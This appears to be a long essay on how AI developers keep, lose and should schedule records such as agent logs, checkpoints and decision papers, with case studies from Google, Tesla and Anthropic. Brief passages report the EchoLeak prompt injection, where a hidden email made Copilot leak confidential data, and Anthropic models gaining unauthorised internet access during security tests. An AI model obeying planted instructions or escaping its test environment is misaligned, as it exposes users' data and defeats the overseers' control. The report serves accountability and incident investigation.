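- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

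Ezell and colleagues then list 18 kinds of information and match them to the causes that each can help to identify.

| Category | Information | Causes it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts; logs of scaffolding components | System |
| Activity logs | User prompts; external information, such as web pages the agent read | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces; the model's responses and actions; metadata, such as times, identifiers and location | All three |
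| System documentation and access | System documents and change logs; system artefacts, such as scaffolding code | System |
| System documentation and access | Configurations, such as version, random seed and temperature (a setting for randomness); access to the model and system | All three |
| Tool information | Identity and version; actions and services enabled; documentation and usage guides; access requirements, such as keys; personalisation and stored data; the tool's state; errors and limitations | Contextual |

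Only five of the 18 kinds help investigate cognitive errors. Three (the reasoning traces, the responses and actions, and the metadata) are parts of the activity log. The other two let an investigator rerun the model, but a rerun cannot recover what the model originally did. If a company can protect only one series from early deletion, this is a good reason to choose the activity logs.

The EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025 shows how hard it is to investigate an AI system's failure without detailed records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest causes but not determine which was correct. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified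 them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults would probably need different fixes. An investigator would need the logs, the reasoning traces and the change records for Copilot's defences to determine which fault occurred.

Even a complete log of an agent's actions can omit the state of the tools it used. For example, a full set of screenshots from an agent working in a web browser may not show that the user had accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it.

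They recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. Developers could keep the logs longer from the outset where agents handle money, use people's accounts or see dangerous information. They cite a comparable practice, Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. They do not propose a specific number of days.

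The length of the default retention period is critical because nobody can extend it for logs that have already been deleted. Suppose that incidents take an average of 60 days to discover, and that an undiscovered incident is equally likely to surface on any given day. The share discovered within *T* days is then 1 − e^(−*T*/60). The logs would still exist at discovery for 39% of incidents with a 30-day default, 78% with 90 days, and 95% with 180 days. The 60-day average is only an assumption, and a developer could replace it with the average delay in its own past cases.

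The list in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes evaluation results and safety measures but omits approvals, objections and minutes, which are important to investigators who want to know why a company released a faulty model. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model includes organisational influences among the causes of accidents. A developer should add its decision records to the list.

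### What storage costs

Storage prices help show which of these records a developer could simply keep. The figures below use US prices for Amazon's S3 storage service and assume a single uncompressed copy, with 1 TB equal to 1,000 GB. Standard storage, which gives immediate access, costs $0.023 per GB a month for the first 50 TB, $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 after that, according to Jon Toor of the storage company Cloudian. Deep Archive, a slower service for rarely opened files, costs $0.00099 per GB a month, as Rojas reports in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month* (2026).

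The weights of a trillion-parameter model take 2 TB when stored as 16-bit numbers, which are two bytes each. Resuming training exactly where it stopped also requires the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. A common optimiser, Adam, typically keeps a 32-bit copy of each parameter and two 32-bit running averages. These add 12 bytes per parameter, which brings the checkpoint to 14 TB.

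Suppose a developer has 481 million transcripts averaging 400 KB each. Together they take up about 192 TB. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes transcripts that each hold the equivalent of dozens of pages. At about 3 KB a page, 400 KB is enough for more than 130 pages of plain text, though screenshots would need much more room.

| Holdings | Size | Standard, per month | Deep Archive, per month |
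|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, weights only | 2 TB | $46 | $2 |
| One checkpoint with optimiser state | 14 TB | $322 | $14 |
| 481 million transcripts | 192 TB | $4,274 | $190 |
| A checkpoint with optimiser state every hour for 90 days | 30,240 TB | $635,590 | $29,938 |

Keeping all 481 million transcripts would cost about $51,000 a year in standard storage or $2,300 a year in archive storage. If the company added the same number every month and kept each for two years, it would eventually hold about 4,600 TB, which would cost roughly $4,600 a month in archive storage. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason for a large developer to delete text transcripts.

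Getting files out of the archive costs extra. Finout, a company that tracks cloud spending, puts standard retrieval from Deep Archive at $0.02 per GB plus $0.10 per 1,000 requests. Retrieving all 192 TB would cost $3,840 before request fees. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon S3*, the customer also pays standard storage rates for the temporary copy of the retrieved files, which would add $4,274 if investigators kept it for a month.

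The number of files affects the cost more than their size does. If the company archived each transcript separately, the retrieval requests alone would cost $48,100. AWS also bills for 40 KB of descriptive data with every archived file, which would raise the monthly bill from $190 to about $294. Packing 1,000 transcripts into each file would cut the request charge to about $48, but staff would have to restore a whole file to read one transcript and rewrite it to delete one user's conversation.

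Storage hardware became more expensive in 2026. *The Rise In Drive Prices Is Being Driven By AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that hard drives and solid-state drives had doubled in price. The storage company NetApp raised prices for its hard-drive systems by up to 40% at the end of October, according to *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026). Even if Amazon doubled its archive price, storing the transcripts would cost only about $380 a month.

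Developers need to choose which checkpoints to keep, because hourly copies with optimiser state would cost about $7.6 million a year in standard storage, and a developer has many runs. Suppose a developer instead kept the weights once a day for 90 days, and the optimiser state as well at ten further points, such as the end of each stage. That would take 320 TB and cost about $317 a month in archive storage, roughly 1% of the price of archiving every hourly copy. An investigator could still test the daily copies to find the day a behaviour appeared. To look more closely, the investigator could resume training from the nearest full checkpoint, if the developer had also kept the code and the order of the data.

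### Training records that developers have published

A few developers have published enough of their working records to show what near-complete retention involves. In 2022, Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in which the engineers on duty recorded what went wrong and what they tried. Over about two months, they manually restarted the run at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss rose out of control, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also changed the optimiser at one point, but progress soon stalled and they changed it back. A loss curve would show that something happened at each of these points, but not what the engineers believed or why they intervened. The logbook is about a hundred pages long and takes up almost no storage compared with a single checkpoint.

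Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, includes 154 checkpoints of each model. EleutherAI saved one before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The closely spaced early checkpoints cover the period when a model usually changes fastest. A developer deleting some of its own checkpoints could keep the rest in a similar pattern, with extra ones around any change to the data or the learning rate.

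The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, code, logs and checkpoints from each stage. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, which take about 64 GB to store at 16 bits each, roughly a thirtieth of what a trillion-parameter model needs. Open projects can keep so many checkpoints partly because their models are small.

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its experiments as they happen. Researchers describe a planned experiment on a public page, submit the code for review and then run it with public live logs. They therefore record the experiment's purpose before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder to invent a better reason afterwards. When Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, the loss repeatedly jumped. The team's published account includes failed repairs as well as the change to the model's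 design that worked.

These projects show that engineers can keep a candid log during a difficult run without stopping the work. They are incomplete examples for a commercial developer, though, because they publish little or nothing about users' conversations and seldom have to record an argument over whether to delay a profitable product.

### Keeping everything or deleting on schedule

A developer might decide never to delete any transcripts, since they are so cheap to store and nobody knows in advance which ones an investigator will need. The German archivist Hans Booms said that appraisal for future research required archivists to be clairvoyant, and incidents are harder to foresee than historians' interests. Historians can often work from a sample because they are studying a general pattern, but an investigator may need one particular transcript, which a small sample would probably omit.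 Suppose that an agent misused a password in 100 of the 481 million transcripts, and the company kept a random 0.1% of them. The chance that the sample contains even one of the 100 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

Schellenberg objected to keeping everything mainly because scholars could not find what they needed in it. That objection is weaker now that software can search millions of files and language models can read them. But searching is little help if transcripts lack a model version or a date.

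Privacy and security are better reasons to delete records. Privacy law limits how long a company may keep some user data, and any store of private conversations or unreleased models is a target for thieves. Encryption and offline storage reduce the risk of theft, but someone must still hold the decryption keys.

Companies may also want to delete records that could be used against them in court. Ezell and colleagues observe that uncertainty about liability already discourages organisations from documenting incidents. A company may reasonably decline to keep every casual message for ever, but fear of litigation could also lead it to destroy the evidence an investigator most needs. Jenkinson's worry about biased selection applies here, even though he trusted the office that created the records to do the deleting. Setting the rules before an incident gives staff less room to choose what to delete,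 especially if someone outside the team has to approve the rules.

The choice also depends on the type of record. Decision papers, run logs and lists of data are small and impossible to recreate, so a developer has little reason ever to destroy them. Intermediate checkpoints are bulky, and keeping a well-chosen few preserves most of their value. Users' transcripts are cheap to store but sensitive, so they need a time limit, but one long enough for incidents to come to light. A developer can set these rules in a retention schedule.

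### A draft retention schedule

A retention schedule lists an organisation's record series and gives each one a trigger, a period, a final action and an owner. The trigger is the event that starts the period, and the owner is the person who must ensure the final action happens. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) marks series of lasting value as "permanent" on its schedules. According to *The Paper Chase*, offices without such a system commonly let records pile up until they become a burden, then destroy some by more or less improvised decisions.

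The schedule below is for an invented developer. Its periods are suggestions, and the law may require longer or shorter ones.

| Series | Trigger | Period | Final action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoints and the software that runs them | Retirement of the last model built from them | 10 years | Review for permanent keeping | Head of infrastructure |
| Selected intermediate checkpoints | Release or abandonment of the model | 5 years | Keep one per stage; destroy the rest | Head of training |
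| Other intermediate checkpoints | End of the training stage | 90 days | Destroy | Head of training |
| Run records: code version, settings, loss logs, engineers' notes | Release or abandonment of the model | 10 years | Transfer to archive | Head of training |
| Lists of training data, sampling plans and filtering decisions | Release or abandonment of the model | Permanent | Transfer to archive after 2 years | Head of data |
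| Evaluation transcripts, outcomes, environment images and grader versions | Release or abandonment of the model | 5 years | Archive those behind release decisions; destroy the rest | Head of evaluations |
| Agent activity logs, ordinary use | End of the session | 180 days | Destroy | Head of operations |
| Agent activity logs, higher-risk use | End of the session | 2 years | Review, then destroy | Head of operations |
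| Versions and change logs of system prompts, scaffolding, filters and tools | Replacement of the version | 10 years | Transfer to archive | Head of product |
| Release decisions: test summaries, approvals, objections, messages | The decision | Permanent | Transfer to archive after 5 years | Company secretary |

Suppose an ordinary agent session ends on 3 March. The schedule allows its log to be deleted 180 days later, on 30 August. If a customer complains on 20 June that the agent deleted a file, the head of operations suspends deletion of that log and any others that might show the same fault. The system prompt and tool versions are kept for much longer, so the investigator can still match them to the log. A legal hold would suspend deletion in the same way.

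If nobody complains, the deletion software checks on 30 August that deletion has not been suspended, then destroys the log. It records the series, the dates covered, the rule it applied and the time. An investigator who later finds no log for 3 March can use this entry to distinguish routine deletion from a fault or a cover-up.

Event-based triggers work only if someone reports the event. If a team abandons a model without recording it, the retention period for the model's checkpoints does not start. The company then pays for storage it no longer needs, but loses no evidence. The 90-day rule for other checkpoints is riskier, because engineers must select the important ones before the period ends, when they might still be looking for the cause of a fault. The head of training should therefore confirm the selection before the software deletes anything.

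The schedule should also list logs that the developer has agreed not to keep. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some approved customers agreements under which the developer stores no data by default. An investigator who knows that the developer has no logs can immediately ask the customer for its own, before the customer deletes them under its own retention rules.

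## Why companies lose track of their records

A retention schedule covers only the records a company knows it has. Companies also hold unmanaged records, which have no known owner, description or retention period. Some of what an investigator wants may never have been recorded.

### Four explanations for a missing log

If an investigator asks a company for a safety filter's log for 3 March and the company replies, "We don't have it," that could mean four different things.

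| Condition | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Never captured | The filter ran, but nobody had set it to write a log | Change the software so that it records the activity, and test that it does |
| Captured but not described | The log is in a folder called "tmp_old2", with no owner, date or model version | Search the company's storage, then describe the series and give it an owner |
| Captured and then lost | A clean-up script or a failed disk erased the log | Keep a second copy, and make clean-up scripts follow the retention schedule |
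| Deliberately destroyed | Someone decided that the log should no longer exist | Require approval from outside the team, document each deletion, and suspend deletion when an investigation is likely |

A remedy achieves little unless it fits the cause of the loss. Extra storage doesn't help a company whose filter never wrote a log, and a ban on deletion preserves an undescribed log without making it easier to find. A company can often recover from a missing description, because the file still exists and archivists have methods for finding it, but it can seldom recover from the other three causes.

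Deliberate destruction is often legitimate, as when a company follows its retention schedule and documents the deletion. If an automatic deletion rule erases a log before anyone suspects an incident, the loss is accidental. But if a manager learns of the incident and knowingly leaves the same rule running, the company has in effect chosen to destroy the log.

Management researchers have studied a related problem, organisational forgetting, which is the loss of what an organisation's people know how to do. In a 2004 study of hotels in Cuba with foreign partners, Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips classified forgetting by whether it was accidental or intentional and whether the knowledge was new or established. They found that organisations can lose new knowledge because nobody works to retain it. Unlike know-how, files can survive on a disk after everyone who knew about them has left.

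Nobody has a good estimate of how much material companies have lost track of. Software vendors publish figures for "dark data", which usually means data that a company stores but does not use. Veritas put it at 52% of stored data in 2016, and Splunk at 55% in 2019. Both companies sold products for managing or searching data, and both relied on surveys that asked managers to estimate how much dark data they had, though the managers knew little about it. Unused data may also be well managed, like a closed case file in a labelled box.

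A percentage by volume is a poor measure of evidence in any case. The hourly checkpoints priced in the previous section take up 30,240 TB, and the 481 million transcripts take up 192 TB. A developer that held both and lost track of every transcript would have a dark share of only 0.6%.

### Tools that nobody treats as record systems

Much of the evidence in a company accumulates in tools that staff adopted for purposes other than record-keeping. Google's internal chat system is a well-documented example because the company's handling of it became an issue in antitrust cases that Epic Games and others brought over the Android app store. According to Judge James Donato's findings in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023), Google's head of information governance testified that staff typically used Chat for quick questions, such as an invitation to coffee, or for personal news.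 Donato found that they routinely used it for substantive business, including matters at the centre of the case. A company that regards a tool as a place for casual conversation has little reason to put a records manager in charge of it.

AI developers also overlook the value of some of their records. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he observes that many companies collect "incident analogues" such as user complaints, bug reports and notes of flaws in a model. An engineer has no further use for a bug report once it is closed, and may never consider that it is also the earliest evidence of a harm.

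Jenkinson would have valued records whose creators were thinking only of their own work. If a company turned every chat room into a formal record system, staff might take their frank discussions elsewhere. This happened on a small scale at Google, where one employee invited comments on a document but asked colleagues to move anything sensitive to a chat or video call. It therefore seems better to give each tool an owner who decides how long to keep its contents, and to let people write as they normally do.

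### Default settings that delete or scatter

Donato's findings show how far the survival of a message at Google depended on where someone had typed it.

| Where an employee wrote it | How long Google kept it by default |
|---|---|
| One-to-one chat, history off | 24 hours |
| One-to-one chat, history on | 30 days |
| Group chat or unthreaded room, history on | 18 months |
| Threaded room (history always on) | 18 months |
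| Email | 18 months |
| Document in Google Drive | Until the employee removed it |

Chat history was off by default everywhere except in threaded rooms, and chats with history off were deleted after a day. If an employee pasted part of a chat into a document, that copy was kept indefinitely, so a few fragments of a discussion could survive in several places after the chat itself was gone. Engineering tools can also delete records by default. GitHub Actions, which many teams use to run automated tests, deletes its logs after 90 days unless someone changes the setting.

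A default retention period takes effect even if nobody has considered how long to keep the records, as the Apertus team found when its cluster deleted data. Any administrator can change the setting, and short retention has legitimate purposes. Google's witness named privacy, lower storage costs, security and productivity, and Donato accepted that the company was free to choose any period before the lawsuits began.

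A developer that considers how long to keep records can set a different default. Forum users discussing lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quoted a notice in which Anthropic required 30 days' retention for all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including traffic through other companies' services. That gives investigators a minimum to rely on, but 30 days is short, since in 2026 Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own incidents.

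### Departures, reorganisations and mergers

When people leave, they take with them the knowledge of what their files mean. In 2009, US government auditors reported that staff in the nuclear weapons programme no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material used in some warheads. The programme had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had since retired or left.

However, better notes might not have been enough. Scientists at Los Alamos found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so they could not have recorded it as important. Companies can also lose knowledge for reasons other than turnover. Linda Argote and colleagues found in 1990 that wartime shipyards quickly lost what they had learned about building ships, but they could not attribute the loss to staff leaving. AI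 developers therefore have a reason to use software that records the whole configuration of a run, including the settings that engineers think are irrelevant.

Files can also become inaccessible when employees leave. Thorsten Ries, a digital forensics specialist quoted in Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last*, says that cloud services such as Google Docs can hold the most detailed histories of a file, but that these are hard to extract without the owner's password and second login step. Ries was discussing donated archives. A company controls its employees' accounts, so it can avoid this problem by transferring the files before it closes an account.

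Reorganisations leave records without an owner even when the staff remain. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Google combined its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023. After each change, somebody had to take over the old teams' folders, test results and chat rooms, though neither change proves that any records were lost. A series register like the Australian one makes these handovers manageable, provided someone keeps it up to date.

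Records are harder to keep track of in mergers and insolvencies, because a buyer wants the products and staff and may not know what else it has acquired. But well-described records can survive the company's failure. When the travel firm Thomas Cook collapsed in 2019, the record office in Leicestershire took in its historical archive, which was already organised. A record office would be much less likely to accept unlabelled cloud folders.

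### New formats and platforms

Digital files also depend on software that companies replace. Mike Quinn, who runs the preservation company Preservica, told Scientific American that files become unreadable when their formats become obsolete. His company sells a remedy, and other specialists consider the danger overstated. David Rosenthal, of a digital preservation programme at Stanford, argued in 2010 that formats widely used since the web arrived had hardly ever become unreadable, because free software could still open them.

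Rosenthal's argument is persuasive for ordinary documents, and an investigator who arrives after a year is unlikely to find files in an obsolete format. Moving files between systems is a more immediate risk. The social network Myspace admitted in 2019 that, during a server migration, it had lost photos, videos and songs that users had uploaded more than three years earlier. A move can also damage the files that survive it. Christopher Prom, of the University of Illinois library, warns that careless conversion can misrepresent the original. This appears to have happened to emails about Jeffrey Epstein that the US Justice Department released with rendering errors.

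### Paying now for a benefit later

The team that looks after a record spends time and money on it now, while the benefit may go years later to an investigator, a court or another team. People underestimate such benefits. During a shortage of magnetic tape in the 1970s and 1980s, NASA erased and reused many old tapes. In 2009 it concluded that these had probably included the best-quality video of the first Moon landing.

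Google cited the cost of storing chats, but its witness knew of no study of what preserving them would cost, even for just the people involved in the one case. Labour is a more serious expense. Spending one minute describing each of 481 million transcripts would take about 8 million hours, or a year's work for some 4,000 people. Testing software can add the descriptions with almost no extra work, but someone has to write that code before anybody asks for the information.

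Good records sometimes benefit a company quickly, which weakens the economic explanation. An engineering manager who remembers a loss like the Apertus team's discarded training run may pay for good records without thinking of investigators. But engineers seldom need approvals, objections or the logs of a retired model for their own work, so the economic incentive to neglect records probably most affects those that matter most for accountability.

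### Fear of what a court may read

A company may also avoid making or keeping records because an opponent could use them in a lawsuit. McGregor argues that this discourages companies from documenting harm from AI. A claimant seeking damages has to show harm, and an honest internal account of the harm and its causes would help prove the case. McGregor thinks the risk has grown as courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

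Google's chats are the best evidence that such fears affect recordkeeping. Its lawyers trained employees to "Communicate with Care". In one exercise, a tired employee has drafted a resentful email to a manager, and one option is to send an "off the record" chat instead. Google's slides marked this as a poor choice, but described it as "Better than sending the email, but not without risk", because the manager might copy the chat into a document. Google also told staff that the aim was not to hide problems. Employees still saw the advantages of disappearing messages, and Donato quotes several discussing whether to turn history off because a court might see what they wrote.

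Epic sued Google in August 2020, and Google issued a legal hold the next month. The company automatically preserved the emails of the roughly 360 employees under the hold. When chat history was off, it left each employee to decide which chats were relevant and save them, and it did not check whether they did. One former vice president saved nothing and did not know whether a type of contract central to the claims was at issue. Another employee, Tian Lim, thought it was enough to summarise important chats in other documents. Asked about saving the chats themselves, Lim said, "I'm under so many legal holds, it's impossible to think that way."

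Google could have switched history on for everyone under the hold, but did not until February 2023. Donato concluded that it had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to deprive its opponents of them. He ordered Google to pay the legal costs of the dispute and later told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have been unfavourable to the company. The jury found for Epic in December 2023.

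In its case over Google's search engine, the US Department of Justice (2023) alleged that Google had destroyed chats every 24 hours for nearly four years after it should have stopped. According to the department, Google defended its longstanding practice and replied that the government should have realized sooner that chats were being deleted. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but he imposed no sanctions over the chats because sanctions would not have changed that finding. He warned that companies that leave preservation to their employees do so at their own risk. In a separate case about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in 2025 that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but that the other evidence made them unnecessary. Texas and other states have made similar allegations, and Edelman notes in *Google Android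 Tying Confirmed Unlawful* that they cite a 2008 Google memo as evidence of intent.

The law also gives companies reasons to keep records. A company may need them for its defence, and destroying them can make a jury distrust it. McGregor himself thinks counting incidents is the best way for companies to show that their products are becoming safer. The threat of sanctions seems a weak deterrent, though, since two of the three judges imposed none. It also applies only once a company can foresee a lawsuit, so it gives no one a reason to write a frank account of a near miss.

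McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but an investigator might later find, for example, a requirement to block access to stored passwords with no account of the incident that prompted it. Legal protection for candid safety records might reduce the legal risk of keeping the full account.

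### Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

Companies can lose records without meaning to. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that one software setting had caused a gap in its records. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. It also runs platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers, so that it can use the ratings in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking on these platforms and the recording of flagged traffic, so nothing reached the staff who would have reviewed it.

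The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but not the alerts that would have identified which conversations to read. In the terms used above, it never captured the alerts, and it captured the conversations without the description that would have made them useful.

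To fill the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That conclusion depends heavily on how well Sonnet 5 identified harmful conversations. The review also came too late for anyone to question a contractor at the time.

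A log with no entries looks the same whether nothing has happened or the logging is off. Anthropic could have exposed the fault early by sending a harmless test message that the classifier was bound to flag and checking that an alert arrived. But someone first had to realize that the platforms needed a record, and Anthropic acknowledged that its February 2026 risk report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised that report's rating of the risk posed by its models from "very low" to "low", and it thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other such problems exist.

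In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It also plans to "gather, centralize, and maintain logs" of all critical AI development, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judges that it is not close to reaching this goal. Many developers may have gaps like this one, but Anthropic's is known because the company looked for it and published what it found.

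### Outside testers, short-lived environments and fast releases

AI developers often pay other companies to build and run evaluations, which divides the records of a single test between two organisations. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet during security tests. The same partner built the environments for all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three cases the company disclosed to a misconfiguration in the partner's environment.

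The model's instructions in these tests described a simulation with no internet access. Anyone who read the transcripts and trusted the instructions would have concluded that the attacks were imaginary. The network logs would have shown the connections to real websites, but the organisation that runs the network usually keeps those logs. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at the testing company Irregular had noticed unusual outbound traffic before 23 July, and what had happened to the network logs. An outside partner can also help, because it may hold a second copy that the developer cannot alter. The contract needs to state which logs each side keeps and for how long.

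Test environments are also short-lived. Software creates one for each run and deletes it afterwards so that the next run starts clean. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing such environments, keeps its record of events for only an hour by default. Engineers may be able to rebuild an environment from its saved image, but the image may not include network rules set on the host computer. If a fault in those rules let a model out, the rebuilt environment would lack that fault.

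When a company releases models quickly, its staff forget earlier tests sooner. One of the four cases involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August, after scanning about 481 million transcripts. By then the company had moved on to Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It still had the January transcripts and could identify the checkpoint, but it had no earlier reason to look at the transcripts. Frequent releases can also help recordkeeping, because a team that repeats the same tests every few weeks has good reason to automate them, and automated tests can record their context the same way every time.

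## Finding records a company does not know it holds

Anthropic had the transcripts of its January incident for about seven months before anyone looked at them. Archivists' procedure for companies in this position is the records survey, a systematic search to find out what records an organisation has, where they are and who is responsible for them.

### The steps of a records survey

The surveyor begins by listing what the organisation does, much as Cook recommended for appraisal, because functions outlast the teams that carry them out. An AI developer's list might have forty entries, such as choosing training data, testing for dangerous behaviour, answering users' complaints and approving releases. The surveyor also needs old organisation charts and budgets, which may reveal work done by teams that no longer exist.

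Next, the surveyor interviews the people who carry out each function, starting with anyone who is about to leave. The surveyor might ask an engineer to describe the last test they ran, and to show on screen what they opened, wrote and saved. This works better than asking what records they keep, because many people think of records as contracts and minutes and will answer "none". The engineer may then mention a spreadsheet of odd results that nobody else knows about. The surveyor also asks who did the job before.

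People in interviews can only mention the records they remember, so the surveyor also lists the company's systems and suppliers. Invoices are a good source, because a forgotten cloud account usually still produces a bill. The surveyor then compares this list with the interviews. A storage account that nobody mentioned may hold the work of a dissolved team, and staff may be using a tool the company doesn't pay for through somebody's personal account. Each supplier also has to explain what records it holds for the company and when it deletes them.

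File and folder names can mislead, so the surveyor opens a random sample of files from each location. If 5% of the transcripts in a folder lack their final steps, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The surveyor should work on copies, because starting an old machine can overwrite part of its disk.

The surveyor then groups the contents into series and describes each one. Finally, the company gives every series an owner and a retention period. It should suspend automatic deletion in the surveyed locations until it has done this. Part of the result for an invented developer might look like this:

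| Location | What led the surveyor there | What the sample showed | Owner and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage account "eval-scratch" | An invoice | Complete transcripts of the password test, without the grader's version | Head of evaluations; 5 years |
| Chat room for night duty | An interview | Decisions to restart training runs, with reasons | Head of training; 10 years |
| Testing partner's server | A contract | Network logs that the partner overwrites every 30 days | Head of evaluations; copy monthly, keep 5 years |
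| Former manager's documents | The list of closed accounts | Objections to a release | Company secretary; permanent |

### Backlogs and failing firms

A survey usually finds more records than anyone has time to describe in detail. Archives have the same problem with collections that arrived years ago and are still uncatalogued. Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner argued in *More Product, Less Process* (2005) that archivists made these backlogs worse by tidying every folder, even removing paper clips, before letting readers use a collection. They recommended describing most large modern collections by series, and suggested that an archivist could process them at about four hours per cubic foot.

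The saving would be even greater with digital files. If the 481 million transcripts fell into 2,000 series and each series took four hours to describe, the work would take 8,000 hours, or about a year for four people, instead of 8 million hours. A reader could not find a particular transcript from these descriptions alone, but would know which series to search.

Archivists often have to describe files without knowing who made them. They look for clues in the files, such as user names, dates and code versions, and they keep everything in its original order, because the arrangement of the folders may be the only evidence of provenance. If they still can't identify the creator, they should say so in the description, because "Found in the Safety Evaluations team's storage; creator unknown" is more useful to an investigator than a confident guess.

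Technical backlogs also need people who understand the work. The Ballast Trust, a Scottish charity, sorts and catalogues the technical records of shipbuilders and engineering firms with the help of volunteers, some of whom worked in those industries. A retired draughtsman may recognise a ship's plan that an archivist could not identify. An AI developer could pay a former engineer for a few days' help with an abandoned folder.

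When a company is failing, there is much less time to find its records. In England and Wales, the last liquidator of a company that closed through a voluntary winding-up may destroy its records a year after the company is dissolved. The Crisis Management Team for Business Archives, a British rescue scheme, brings together The National Archives, the Business Archives Council and other bodies to act before records are destroyed. Its members watch for companies in trouble and contact the administrators or liquidators, who may not know that the company has an archive. They then help establish what records exist and who owns them, and look for a record office that will take them. The Business Archives Council helped place Thomas Cook's archive in Leicestershire.

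Such a scheme would be harder to run for a failed AI developer. Boxes of paper stay in a basement until somebody moves them, but a cloud provider may delete an account when the customer stops paying. Buyers would want the model weights but might see millions of users' conversations as a liability. The British scheme is also mainly for saving records of historical value, so a record office might decline a large store of recent, private transcripts even if an investigator was likely to need them.

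### Tesla's missing crash data

A company can search for a record it holds and not find it. This happened to Tesla after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee, the driver of a Model S with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, had bent down to look for a dropped phone when the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

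The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explains where the evidence should have been. After a crash, the car's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system indexes the snapshot under the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks the files, spreads them across its servers and indexes them by trip. Tesla can use them to make a video of what the car detected.

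The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found camera footage and diagnostic logs but could not find the snapshot under either identifier, and concluded that the car had never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol.

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how an outside expert found the data. Tesla proposed switching on the car's Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, greentheonly, objected that this could destroy evidence, and instead worked from a forensic copy and found the data within minutes. The car had marked its own copy of the data for deletion, but the computer also held confirmation that Tesla had received the data moments after the crash.

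Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025 that Tesla had possessed the data since the start of the lawsuit and had negligently failed to find it. She was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She refused to decide the case against Tesla as a penalty, partly because the plaintiffs had the data in time for the trial, but she ordered the company to pay for recovering and testing it.

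The condition of the server copy remains disputed. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data.

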